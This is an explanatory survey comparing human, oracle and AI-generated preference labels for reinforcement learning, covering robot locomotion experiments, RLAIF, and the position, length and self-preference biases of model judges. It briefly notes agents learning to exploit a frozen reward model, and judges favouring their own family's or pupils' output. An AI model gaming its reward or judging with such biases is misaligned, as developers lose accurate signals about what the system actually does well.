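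| Task | Return with human labels | Return with oracle labels | Human lead | Label agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Human labels led in every task, but the lead is weaker evidence than it looks. After so little training, even a policy trained on the benchmark's reward had probably made little progress at running, so matching it is a modest achievement. The team also doesn't report how much these figures varied between runs, and the lead disappears in the averages up to step 190,000.

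The agreement figures also count every tie among the human labels as a mismatch, because the oracle never called a tie in this round. If a fifth of the labels for running had been ties, for example, agreement on the rest would have been 73% instead of 58%. In any case, the task with the lowest agreement also had the smallest difference in returns. Two labellers can disagree often and still produce similar policies, since many disagreements concern pairs that hardly affect the learned reward.

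### What the benchmark's score leaves out

When Metcalf and colleagues looked at the behaviour people had taught, they noticed that the walk was really a run, with both feet off the ground at once. The policy's score did not suffer for it. *Residual Reward Models* gives the benchmark's formula for walking, which comes to

$$R = R_{\text{stand}} \cdot \frac{5\,\min(\max(v, 0),\, 1) + 1}{6}$$

where $v$ is the forward speed in metres per second. $R_{\text{stand}}$ runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how high and how upright the torso is. A fully upright body earns the maximum at 1 metre per second and also at 3. At half a metre per second it earns only 0.58 of the maximum. If people had wanted a gentle stroll and training had given them exactly that, the experiment would have counted their labels as a partial failure, and labels that produced a sprint as a success.

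The labellers who taught the robot to run may not have made a mistake either, because running satisfies the instructions for the walking task. Metcalf and colleagues took those instructions from Christiano and colleagues, who had told labellers to favour the robot whose centre moved to the right and to settle close cases by how high the centre was.

The 2017 team anticipated a related problem. The original rewards for its robotics tasks penalised large joint torques, which people can't see in a video, so the team removed those penalties before comparing human labellers with the oracle. This made the comparison fairer, but it corrected only for a difference the team had thought of.

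The benchmark's reward sometimes produces plainly worse labels than people do. *Preference Transformer* (2023) shows two clips of a four-legged robot in a maze. The computed label favours the clip in which the robot is nearer the goal, but the human label favours the other because the robot in the first clip has flipped over. In another pair, the computed label does not account for a walking robot falling down.

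Researchers nevertheless tend to treat any departure from the benchmark as error. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the benchmark's reward on 60% of pairs in one dataset of a simulated hand handling a pen, and on 55% in another. The paper describes these labels as exceptionally noisy and attributes its method's poor results to them. But random answers would have contradicted the benchmark about half the time. Unless the 60% rate comes from a small sample or a fault in the data, people tended to prefer the clips with the lower reward. Collecting more votes and taking the majority would not remove that preference, which may not be an error.

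A fairer test would score policies by something other than the reward that produced the oracle's labels. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) came close to this in a driving simulator. It compared labels from about 100 hired people with no background in robotics with labels computed from a hand-written driving reward with eight components, and scored policies by how often the car succeeded in the manoeuvre. Averaged over three kinds of traffic situation, the car succeeded 71% of the time after training on human labels, 63% on computed labels and 70% on the hand-written reward itself. About three-quarters of the advantage over computed labels came from left turns, where the car succeeded 70% of the time with human labels and 52% with computed ones. The policies trained on human labels also drove more cautiously and kept to the rules better. With three runs per condition, this is modest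 evidence, but it points the opposite way from the late rounds of the walker experiment.

### Why people start ahead and finish behind

Metcalf and colleagues attribute the early human lead to ties. The crowd called some pairs equal, which the oracle never did, and Lee and colleagues had already found that a simulated labeller that calls ties can be more useful than an oracle on a four-legged walking task. The explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by repeating the first round with an oracle that called ties on close pairs, or without the crowd's ties. Ties were also the only way the crowd's doubts could reach the reward model, because the team trained it on the majority's answer, so a vote of 26 to 24 counted the same as 50 to 0.

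People may also have judged clips by what was likely to happen next. In 2017 another reviewer of Christiano and colleagues suspected that people judge by something like value, meaning how much reward the agent is likely to earn from its current position, rather than strictly by reward. In the first round of the walker experiment, the body was mostly flailing, and a person might have preferred a body that was about to get its legs underneath it, even if it had earned no more reward so far. The same habit would explain the human advantage in Enduro.

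An experiment with a delivery-van game gives this idea some support. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people to judge by regret or by summed reward, then tested what an algorithm could learn from their labels. The algorithm learned near-optimal behaviour more often from the labels of people trained to use regret than from those of untrained people. It did comparatively poorly with labels from people trained to use summed reward, as an oracle does. Training people to judge more like an oracle therefore does not reliably make their labels more useful.

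If careless or confused answers made the human labels less useful, keeping only the pairs on which people agreed should help. Metcalf and colleagues tested this with the first round's labels, training on the 100 pairs with the most agreement, the 100 with the least, or 100 chosen at random.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| 100 with the most agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
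| 100 with the least agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

Choosing the pairs with the most agreement did worse than choosing at random for standing and walking, and made little difference for running. Perhaps people agree most when one segment is obviously better, and a reward model trained only on obvious cases learns little about the rest. Choosing the pairs with the least agreement did worst, which counts against the idea that weak preferences are valuable in themselves. The test was crude because, with only 173 usable pairs, the 100 with the most agreement and the 100 with the least had 27 in common.

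The late shortfall is harder to explain, because people agreed with one another more than ever. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Metcalf and colleagues argue that people find it harder to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. But they also take the rising agreement as a sign that choosing had become easier.

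The explanation may differ between tasks. In the last round, people called ties on walking and running about as often as they preferred one segment, so they may indeed have struggled to tell good attempts apart. On standing, ties became steadily rarer, and by the eighth round people agreed strongly on most pairs. But standing was also the task on which people matched the oracle least over the course of training, and the one on which their policies fell furthest behind. Random error is a poor explanation for 50 people agreeing with one another but not with the oracle. They were more likely looking for something that the benchmark's reward leaves out. For this body, three-quarters of the standing reward depends on the height of the torso and a quarter on how upright it is, and none of it depends on whether the body keeps still or looks balanced. Nobody asked the participants what they were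 looking for, or had people judge the finished policies, so this explanation remains a guess.

The gap opened when the labels stopped, which suggests another cause. The policies then trained for another 310,000 steps, well over half the total, on reward models that no longer changed, and Ibarz and colleagues had seen agents in several games learn to exploit a reward model once it was frozen. The oracle's reward models were frozen at the same time, but they had learned from the reward used for the final score, so they probably matched it more closely. An experiment that kept collecting human labels until the end would show how much of the gap comes from stopping early.

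### Whether the ranking of methods survives

Metcalf and colleagues conclude that their results justify using simulated labellers to develop new methods. However, they tested only one algorithm, and an experimenter who uses an oracle in place of people mainly needs to know whether the method that does better with oracle labels also does better with human labels. Human labels could lower every method's score without changing the ranking, or reverse the ranking without changing the average score.

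Yuan and colleagues published enough results to check. They worked offline, which means that the policy learns from a fixed recording of earlier behaviour and never tries anything out. They used three training algorithms, called IQL, CQL and TD3BC, with two designs of reward model. The simple design scores each step by itself, while the other, a transformer, takes the earlier steps into account. These are the average scores on nine datasets of simulated bodies walking, running and hopping:

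| Algorithm and reward model | Computed labels | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| TD3BC, simple | 74.8 | 51.9 |
| IQL, simple | 73.7 | 73.3 |
| IQL, transformer | 69.9 | 69.1 |
| TD3BC, transformer | 63.3 | 71.8 |
| CQL, transformer | 52.1 | 55.7 |
| CQL, simple | 50.9 | 50.1 |

For four of the six combinations, the scores with computed and human labels differed by at most a few points. But the combination that scored highest with computed labels came fifth with human labels. The two rankings have a rank correlation of only 0.37, where 1 would mean the same order. A researcher relying on computed labels would have chosen the simple reward model for TD3BC, and that choice would have lowered the score with human labels by 20 points. The two rankings were much closer in the same study's maze and hand-manipulation tasks, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.94. Each score averages only three runs,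 so some of the difference between the rankings in the first set of tasks may be due to chance.

The Atari results from the same study reverse the earlier ones. With 2,000 labelled pairs per game, human labels did at least as well as computed labels in all five games. Human labels led to scores of 33.5 against 3.0 in Breakout and about 11,300 against 8,200 in Qbert, two of the games in which they had failed before. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a sum of points doesn't capture. Better labelling may also have helped. The annotators saw five worked examples with explanations, and the team discarded the labels of anyone who did badly on pairs that experts had already judged. In a trial on the driving task, these measures raised agreement with the experts to 98%. Working offline probably helped too, because these algorithms keep the policy close to the recorded play,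 where it is less likely to fall into a reward pit.

*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023) also ranked methods using both human and computed labels. Its own method performed best on average with each kind, but one of the other methods did much worse with computed labels than with human ones. The paper warns against treating the two kinds as interchangeable.

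The comparisons from 2025 and 2026 are smaller than the Apple team's, and none has 50 votes per pair, as that one did. *Residual Reward Models* used 400 labels from five volunteers on a task in which a robot arm opens a window. Its method beat PEBBLE, as it had with computed labels. However, the volunteers saw each clip's total reward, which probably brought their labels closer to an oracle's.

Luu and colleagues tested their method on seven datasets, where it averaged 78.6 with computed labels and 75.5 with human ones. The whole difference comes from two datasets of a walking robot. On the other five, the averages were 75.2 with computed labels and 75.6 with human ones. One of the walking datasets already contains a lot of expert behaviour. A policy trained on it with every reward set to zero scored 100.7, compared with 108.1 for computed labels and 90.8 for human ones, so the human labels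 there may have been worse than no labels. The team reports human results only for its own method, so they don't show whether it would keep its lead over the eight rival methods if all of them used human labels.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (September 2026) uses only oracle labels in its main experiments. An appendix reports tests with the crowdsourced labels from Yuan and colleagues. It suggests that labels from many people may combine conflicting preferences, which the tested algorithms may be unable to represent. The paper leaves learning from multiple annotators to future work.

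## How language and vision models produce preference labels

Because a model labeller needs no reward function, it can judge a summary, a piece of advice or a photograph of a robot's workbench. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia et al., 2026) reports that developers of language models increasingly use model labels in place of human ones. Companies also use model judges to moderate content and check the quality of finished systems, according to *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026).

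### One label, step by step

A Google team described the procedure in detail: Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. (This is Harrison Lee, not the Lee of B-Pref.) Their labeller was PaLM 2, a Google language model that came in several sizes, and one of their tasks was to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, the writer has adopted two kittens that turn out to have a parasite, and wants the adoption fee back. One candidate summary mentions the diagnosis and the agency's refusal to cover vet bills. The other gives only the parasite and the wish for a refund. The label comes about as follows:

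1. A program assembles a prompt. It opens with instructions that define a good summary by its coherence, accuracy, coverage and overall quality. The post and the two summaries follow, numbered 1 and 2.
2. The prompt ends by asking which summary is better and why, and the model writes a short rationale. For the kittens, it favoured the fuller summary for its coherence and coverage.
3. The program adds the rationale to the prompt, followed by the words "Preferred Summary=". A language model continues a text by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The program reads off the probabilities of "1" and "2" and rescales them to sum to one.
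4. The program repeats the whole process with the summaries in the opposite order.
5. It averages the two results.

Suppose the fuller summary is number 1 in the first pass, and the token "1" has a probability of 0.60 and "2" has 0.15. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives 0.8 and 0.2. In the second pass the fuller summary is number 2, and it gets 0.6 after rescaling. Averaging the two passes gives a final label of 0.7 for the fuller summary and 0.3 for the other.

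This is a soft label. Its weights replace the 1 and 0 in the reward model's loss, so the loss is smallest when the reward model predicts a 70% chance that the fuller summary is preferred. That corresponds to a gap of about 0.85 between the two summaries' scores. With a label of 1 and 0, training would keep pushing the scores apart however large the gap became.

The second pass protects against a labeller that favours whichever summary comes first. If the model had given 0.8 to whichever came first both times, each summary would average 0.5, and the label would train the reward model to score them equally.

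Lee and colleagues tried several prompts and compared the labels with human ones. A one-line instruction gave 76.1% agreement on summaries. Detailed definitions raised this to 77.4%, and the reasoning step raised it to 78.0%. Worked examples did not help with summaries, and eight of them lowered agreement to 69.8%. Averaging over 16 rationales, generated with more random word choices, also lowered agreement, to as low as 72.8%. In one of the more random rationales for the kitten example, the model credited the shorter summary with mentioning the diagnosis and chose it.

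The reasoning step has done less well in later tests. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages, tested twelve model labellers and found that asking for reasons did not consistently improve their agreement with people. The models could also write reasons that fitted their own verdicts when people disagreed with those verdicts. A developer who finds a sample of rationales convincing has therefore learned little about whether the labels are right.

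### Principles, scores and rubrics

Training on AI comparisons goes back to *Constitutional AI*, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. They wrote a short list of principles in ordinary English. For each pair of responses, they drew one principle and asked a language model which response fitted it better. They used these labels for harmlessness and human labels for helpfulness, and trained one reward model on both. Lee and colleagues point out that Bai's team did not test AI labels against human ones, which left open how the two compare.

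Bai and colleagues also found that when the model reasoned first, it usually stated which response it preferred in its reasoning. The probabilities used as soft labels were then close to 0 or 1 and no longer reflected any doubt. The team got better results by clamping them between 0.4 and 0.6.

A labeller can also do without comparisons. In what Lee and colleagues call direct RLAIF, the prompt asks for a score from 1 to 10 for a single response, $y$, to a prompt, $x$. The program reads the probability of each of the ten possible scores and takes their average:

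$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\, P(i \mid y, x)$$

If the model gives a probability of 0.2 to a score of 6, 0.5 to 7 and 0.3 to 8, the probability-weighted average score is 7.1. The program rescales this to a number between −1 and 1 and uses it as the reward. Averaging separates responses that would otherwise both get a 7.

Direct scoring needs no reward model, so it avoids labels that go out of date as the policy changes. But the labeller must score every response produced during training, while a labeller that compares pairs finishes before reinforcement learning begins. Lee and colleagues used the smallest PaLM 2 for direct scoring to reduce computation.

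Models can judge responses almost as well by scoring each one separately as by comparing them directly. In *TASTE*, a test of research judgement described below, the best model matched experts on 60% of pairs when given both items together and on 58% when it scored them separately.

A rubric splits the judgement into a list of items. The labeller grades a response on each item, such as whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous side effect, and a program combines the grades into one score. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal and colleagues used such scores as a training reward for tasks where no program can check the answer. Developers can see where a rubric's score came from, but somebody has to choose and weight the items. On about a tenth of the pairs in PRIMEAPE, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another, so the weights can determine which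 response scores higher.

Judging each criterion in a separate prompt doesn't reliably improve a model's judgements. Mikhailov and colleagues asked the same models to judge five criteria either in a single prompt or in five separate ones. Using separate prompts made little difference on average without written reasons, but made every model do worse with them.

### Judging pictures of a robot

A vision-language model can label images in much the same way. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave such a model two still images from a robot's experience and a short description of the goal, such as folding a cloth. The model first described each image and compared how close they came to the goal. A second prompt turned this comparison into a label: the first image, the second, or no clear difference. They dropped pairs without a clear difference and trained a reward model on the rest.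 They then trained the policy with a procedure based on PEBBLE, which reuses an agent's past experience.

Wang and colleagues have vision-language models compare images because the scores these models give to single images can be noisy and inconsistent. The labeller also needs only camera images, whereas an engineer writing a reward function for folding cloth needs the positions of the cloth's corners, which a simulator provides but a real robot has to estimate.

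Still images work for goals that a photograph can show, such as a closed drawer or a folded cloth. They work poorly for walking and running, because a photograph of a body in mid-stride does not show its speed or whether it is about to fall. A camera can also miss things that matter, such as how hard a gripper is squeezing.

### How often the labels match people's

On pairs of summaries, the large version of PaLM 2 agreed with human labels 78.0% of the time, the small version 73.8% and the extra-small version 62.7%. The researchers who collected the human labels had estimated that people agreed with one another on 73% to 77% of pairs.

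So the large model seems to agree with people about as often as they agree with one another. But the comparison favours the model, because Lee and colleagues tested it only on pairs that the human labeller was very confident about, and these are presumably easier. On conversations, where they did not apply this filter, their best prompts reached 69.1% agreement for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness.

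Agreement figures also depend on which answers people and models are allowed to give. In PRIMEAPE, people could call a tie, and did so on 95% of pairs when asked which response was less harmful. The table gives results for several models, averaged over languages and five criteria. Accuracy is how often a model's label matches the human label. Macro-F1 is the average of a labeller's F1 scores on the three possible answers, so a labeller that ignores the rarer answers scores poorly.

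| Labeller | Accuracy (%) | Macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 62.3 | 45.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46.6 | 34.8 |
| Phi-4-mini | 25.7 | 21.5 |
| Always the most common human answer | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| Always a tie | 47.7 | 21.3 |

The best model scored 68.8%, barely higher than the 66.0% for a rule that ignores the responses. Macro-F1 shows that the model has learned something the rule doesn't capture, but also that its labels are far from interchangeable with human ones. Combining models did not help, as a majority vote of the best five scored 68.2% and a vote of all twelve scored 63.7%. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

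Some of the shortfall may come from the human annotators. They called ties on naturalness for 2.5% of pairs in Hindi and 95.1% in French. The quality of the responses could explain part of that difference, but the two groups probably also had different standards for calling a tie, which a model can't infer from the responses. The benchmark also has only one human answer per pair and criterion, so it is hard to tell how well a second person would have matched those answers.

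Agreement tends to be even lower on tasks that take specialist knowledge to judge. Szymanski and colleagues (2025) found that language models agreed with experts about two-thirds of the time on such tasks, according to *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026).

### What the labels cost

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label for a pair of summaries cost 6 cents in 2023, against 67 cents for a human one. They based the AI figure on GPT-4's prices at the time. Each label took two passes, each with 830 tokens of input at 3 cents per thousand and 61 tokens of rationale at 6 cents per thousand. They based the human figure on Google's own annotation service, which charged about 11 cents for every 50 words an annotator had to read, and left out the cost of training annotators.

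AI labels have become cheaper since then. Banerjee and colleagues estimated in 2026 that one or two cents covers both writing an example and labelling it. Human labels have not become cheaper. The PRIMEAPE annotators earned an average of $25 an hour and spent 12 minutes on each pair, which comes to $5, though this covered five verdicts with written reasons.

The cost advantage shrinks if the labeller reasons at length. At 2023 prices, lengthening the rationale from 61 tokens to 1,000 would have raised the cost of a label from 6 cents to 17. Recent models often reason for at least that long before they answer, so the price of a label now depends heavily on how much reasoning the developer allows.

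### Position, length and familiar text

Random mistakes partly cancel out as labels accumulate, but model labellers also make some systematic mistakes, which a reward model will learn as if they were preferences. Xia and colleagues point out that adding a few human labels to many AI labels does not generally correct these systematic mistakes.

Language models can favour a response because of its position in the prompt. When each pair was shown in both orders, the large PaLM 2 chose the same position both times for 18% of pairs, nearly always the first. The extra-small version did so for 56%, nearly always the second. More recent models have the same bias. Zarei and colleagues had four models summarise 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, made the summaries nearly equal in length, and had four models judge them. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order changed the winning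 summary in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt.

A judge that tossed a coin would also pick the same position twice half the time, but it would favour neither position. With the article at the top of the prompt, DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest rate, was 52 times as likely to pick the first summary twice as to pick the second twice. With the article at the bottom, it favoured the second summary. Three of the four judges changed which position they favoured when the article moved. The summary next to the article was favoured in seven of eight cases. A developer therefore can't measure a model's position bias once and assume it will be the same with another prompt.

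The usual remedy is to present each pair in both orders and average the results, as Lee and colleagues did, or to drop the pairs on which the two answers conflict. Zarei and colleagues also let the judge answer "equal" and had it reflect on each criterion before deciding. Together, these changes cut disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65%. Part of this reduction comes from how disagreement is measured, since a judge that always answered "equal" would give the same answer in both orders.

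Among the verdicts that stayed the same after the swap, a judge that preferred summary A to B and B to C almost never preferred C to A. These consistent verdicts may still differ from people's, which this experiment did not measure.

**Length.** Zarei and colleagues found that the longer summary won 74% of the pairs in which a judge picked a winner, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. They then equalised the lengths using a program that counted the words in each summary, gave the model the difference from the target and prompted it to redraft, up to 100 times. After this, the longer summary won 57% of pairs, with an average difference of about one word.

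The 74% is not all bias, because a longer summary can cover more of the article and may be better as a result. People also tend to favour longer texts, so a fairer measure of bias is how much more often a model picks the longer response than people do on the same pairs. By that measure, ten of the twelve models in PRIMEAPE were biased towards length.

Equalising the candidates' lengths works when the task has a natural length, as a summary does. It is less suitable for a chatbot, where a good answer may take one word or a thousand and the reward model should learn which length is appropriate.

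**Familiar text.** Models also tend to favour text written by themselves or by closely related models. This bias is hard to measure because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) explains, a model's own text may simply be better. Researchers address this by having different models judge the same text. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which tests medical answers, compares how highly a model ranks its own answer with how highly other models rank it, after correcting for position.

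Models that judge text often, but not always, favour writing by models from their own family. Mikhailov and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with those of people and unrelated models, and found this bias in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with a related writer, mainly in verdicts on naturalness and overall quality. Zarei and colleagues found no overall bias in the one model that both wrote and judged summaries in their experiment.

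The usual remedy for a judge's bias towards text from its own model family is to choose a judge from another family. This matters most when developers compare finished systems or collect responses from several models. In RLAIF, both responses often come from the same policy, so a general bias towards that policy's text favours neither. The judge could still favour whichever response is more like its own writing.

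Some labellers are biased by the name of an option, such as "1" or "A", as well as by its position. One remedy is to estimate this bias and adjust the probabilities before turning them into a label.

### Where experts themselves disagree

Summaries are fairly easy to check against the original text. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on the harder task of choosing the better of two AI safety research proposals. A good choice depends on whether an idea is new, whether it would work and whether the result would matter, and nobody can look up the answers.

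Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, wrote the 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. They first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance.

To get usable labels, the team kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. It also limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion matched these labels an estimated 77% of the time.

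The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time when it reasoned for as long as it could, and 48% when it reasoned briefly. The other models scored as low as about 41%. With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so only Fable 5's 60% result is distinguishable from guessing, and only barely.

Baig and colleagues identified some sources of error. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points, and models with larger shifts tended to have lower scores, even though the team averaged over both orders. Averaging removes the bias from order, but it doesn't help when the model hasn't judged which proposal is better. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on pairs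 that shared a question, but there were only 18 such pairs. When the team showed models examples of researchers' preferences, some models looked for techniques that a particular researcher liked instead of judging the proposal.

The human labels also have limits. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and that the models could not search the web. More time might have changed both sets of answers, but it would not have settled every disagreement, because many came from different expectations about how a technique would generalise or different views of what makes research valuable. When researchers disagree for these reasons, a model that agrees with one must disagree with another.

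## Policies trained on AI labels compared with policies trained on human labels

Agreement between AI and human labels is only indirect evidence about the resulting policies. A more direct test is to train one policy on AI labels and another on human labels, keep everything else as similar as possible, and have people judge the responses. Lee and colleagues published the best-known such test in 2023, which used the PaLM 2 labeller described in the previous section.

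### A tie on short texts

The team used human comparisons that OpenAI and Anthropic had already collected, covering about 92,000 pairs of summaries and more than 40,000 pairs of chatbot replies each for helpfulness and harmlessness. The large PaLM 2 labelled the same pairs again. The team trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, and trained a policy with each. All the reward models and policies were versions of the smallest PaLM 2, and for each task both policies started from the same reference policy.

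For each prompt, three human raters ranked the policies' responses. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the reference policy (164 and 161 characters on average, compared with 132), and raters may have rewarded length. Lee and colleagues therefore also estimated how often each policy would have won if the responses had been equally long.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, adjusted for length | Helpful replies | Helpful replies, adjusted for length |
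|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels beat the reference policy | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels beat the reference policy | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels beat human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |

The adjustment removes more than half of each policy's lead over the reference policy on summaries, but it hardly changes how the two policies compare with each other.

For harmlessness, raters marked each reply as harmful or harmless, because many replies were equally safe and hard to rank. They marked 64% of the reference policy's replies as harmless, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 88% for the policy trained on AI labels. The difference between the two trained policies was statistically significant. This measure doesn't account for usefulness, so a policy that declined every request would score 100%.

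The ties on the other two tasks are less precise than they look. The team used about 2,000 prompts across all its human evaluations. If 500 of them went into one comparison, a result of 50% would be compatible with a true rate of about 46% to 54%. The team also chose the final version of each policy partly by having a language model compare four candidates with the reference policy. If that model's judgments were similar to the labeller's, this step may have favoured the policy trained on AI labels.

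Policies with equal win rates can also have different faults. Lee and colleagues noticed that the policy trained on human labels sometimes invented plausible details, such as the writer's age. The policy trained on AI labels sometimes wrote run-on sentences or ended with a question that was not in the post. Raters scored 70 examples for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and the scores did not differ significantly, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference. The paper presents both policies' summaries of one post as good, but only the policy trained on human labels gives both prices in the post correctly. The writer bought a computer for 5,000 kr and a monitor for 2,000 kr, and the policy trained on AI labels gives the computer's price as 7,000 kr.

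These results cover one family of models from 2023 and responses that take a few seconds or minutes to read. The experiment also reused existing human labels. A company that commissions new labels, with instructions written for its own product, might get better results from human labels than this experiment did.

### Labellers no better than the policy

In the main experiment the labeller was much larger than the policy, so the policy may have improved by learning from a more capable model. Lee and colleagues tested this by repeating the summary experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the labeller. The resulting policy beat the reference policy 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the policy trained with the large labeller. The difference was not significant, and both figures were 59% after adjusting for length, even though the small model's labels had agreed with people's far less often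 than the large model's had.

The small model did even better when it scored responses directly, without a separate reward model. The resulting policy beat the reference policy 74% of the time on summaries and 66% on helpful replies. For helpful replies, the scorer was the same model that training started from, so the policy improved without help from people or a stronger model during reinforcement learning.

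*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) points out that a model can improve in this way only if good behaviour is easier to recognise than to produce. That is plausible for summaries, since checking whether a summary mentions the main point takes less skill than writing one that does. It is much less plausible for research proposals, where models hardly beat chance at picking the ones experts prefer.

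Another of the team's experiments suggests that label quality matters, despite the small labeller's success. The team trained one policy on labels from the one-line prompt and another on labels from the best prompt, which agreed with people's labels only two percentage points more often. Raters preferred the second policy 59% of the time, or 55% after adjustment for length.

Part of the conflict comes from how the team measured success. The same two policies won 63% and 67% of the time against the reference policy, a gap of only four points. Comparing two policies directly is more sensitive than comparing each with a weaker third one, but the team did not directly compare the policies trained on the small and large labellers' labels.

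The experiment is also weak evidence that label agreement predicts the quality of a policy. It involved only two policies, and the reward model trained on the worse labels matched held-out human preferences more often (77.9% of the time) than the one trained on the better labels (74.2%). A developer who chose the reward model that scored higher on this test would have ended up with the worse policy.

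### Labelling responses or writing them

Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) raised a different objection in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*. A model good enough to label responses can usually write good ones too, so a developer could skip the labels and train the policy to imitate that model's responses (supervised fine-tuning). The researchers suspected that AI feedback had looked effective only because developers first trained the policy to imitate a weaker model, then used a stronger one for the labels.

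They tested this with about 46,000 instructions from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and several open models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. They trained each model in the following ways:

- **Imitating the weaker model.** The model learned from responses by GPT-3.5 to all the instructions.
- **AI feedback.** The model imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the instructions. On the other 90%, GPT-4 labelled pairs of responses, and the team trained the model on the labels with DPO.
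- **Imitating the stronger model.** The model learned from responses by GPT-4 to all the instructions, with no preference labels.

GPT-4 then compared each trained model's responses to 805 new instructions with those of an older OpenAI model. For most models, AI feedback raised the win rate by more than ten percentage points over imitating GPT-3.5, though the gain was much smaller for the smallest Llama. But imitating GPT-4 worked at least as well as AI feedback for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the examples and the labels, the labels added little or nothing. The team found the same pattern when Anthropic's Claude replaced GPT-4.

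Sharma and colleagues explain the result with a simple simulation in which 100 possible responses are ranked by quality. A strong model's responses cluster around the 80th percentile and a weak model's around the 40th. The weak model can learn from labels on its own responses to prefer its better attempts, but those attempts rarely include anything near the 80th percentile. Imitating the strong model instead brings it to that level directly.

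This objection does not affect the tie between AI and human labels, because both of Lee's policies began from the same reference policy, but it raises the possibility that neither kind of label was necessary. The reference policy had learned to summarise from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and raters preferred the two trained policies' summaries to the users' summaries 79% and 80% of the time. So the examples were poor, and a policy that imitated the large PaLM 2's summaries might have done as well as the two trained policies, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

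One reply is that a policy of Lee's improved with its own starting model as the scorer, so it had no stronger model to imitate. Dubois and colleagues note, in discussing the limits of their own method, that companies building the most capable models also lack a stronger model to imitate. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) casts doubt on the simulation's premise that training pairs must contain excellent responses. It reports that preference training can succeed even when the better response in each pair is weak, because a model can learn from the difference between the two.

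Sharma and colleagues also limit their claim to AI feedback. They trained no policy on human labels, and they expect human labels to remain useful because people find it much easier to compare answers than to write detailed ones. A language model, by contrast, may need more computation to read an instruction and two long responses than to write one response.

### Judges that favour their own pupils

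In Sharma's experiment, GPT-4 wrote the examples, labelled the pairs and judged the results. The team expected this to favour AI feedback, because DPO trained the models on the same preferences that the evaluation measured. Later research suggests that it may have favoured imitation more than AI feedback.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a judge favours models trained on its output. They had two judges each train a copy of the same small model, and then had both judges compare the copies. Write $W_{\text{own}}$ for the win rate that a copy gets from the judge that trained it, and $W_{\text{other}}$ for the win rate it gets from the other judge. The judge's bias towards its own pupil is

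$$\text{bias} = \frac{W_{\text{own}} - \bar W}{\bar W}, \qquad \bar W = \frac{W_{\text{own}} + W_{\text{other}}}{2}$$

and the leakage score is the average of this bias over the two copies. If each copy wins 60% of the time with its own judge and 40% with the other, the score is 20%.

With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 as the judges, the score was 23.6% when the copies had imitated text written by the judges, equivalent to win rates of about 62% and 38%. When the judges had supplied only preference labels, the score was 5.2%, or about 53% and 47%. The 5.2% figure applies most directly to policies trained on AI labels, though it comes from one small model and one pair of judges. The bias also varies between judges. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost none towards models that had imitated their text.

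If GPT-4 behaved similarly in 2024, it would have given a larger bonus to the models that imitated it than to those trained on its labels. Some of imitation's success in Sharma and colleagues' experiment could then be an artefact. The study did not include a human evaluation, so nobody can tell how much.

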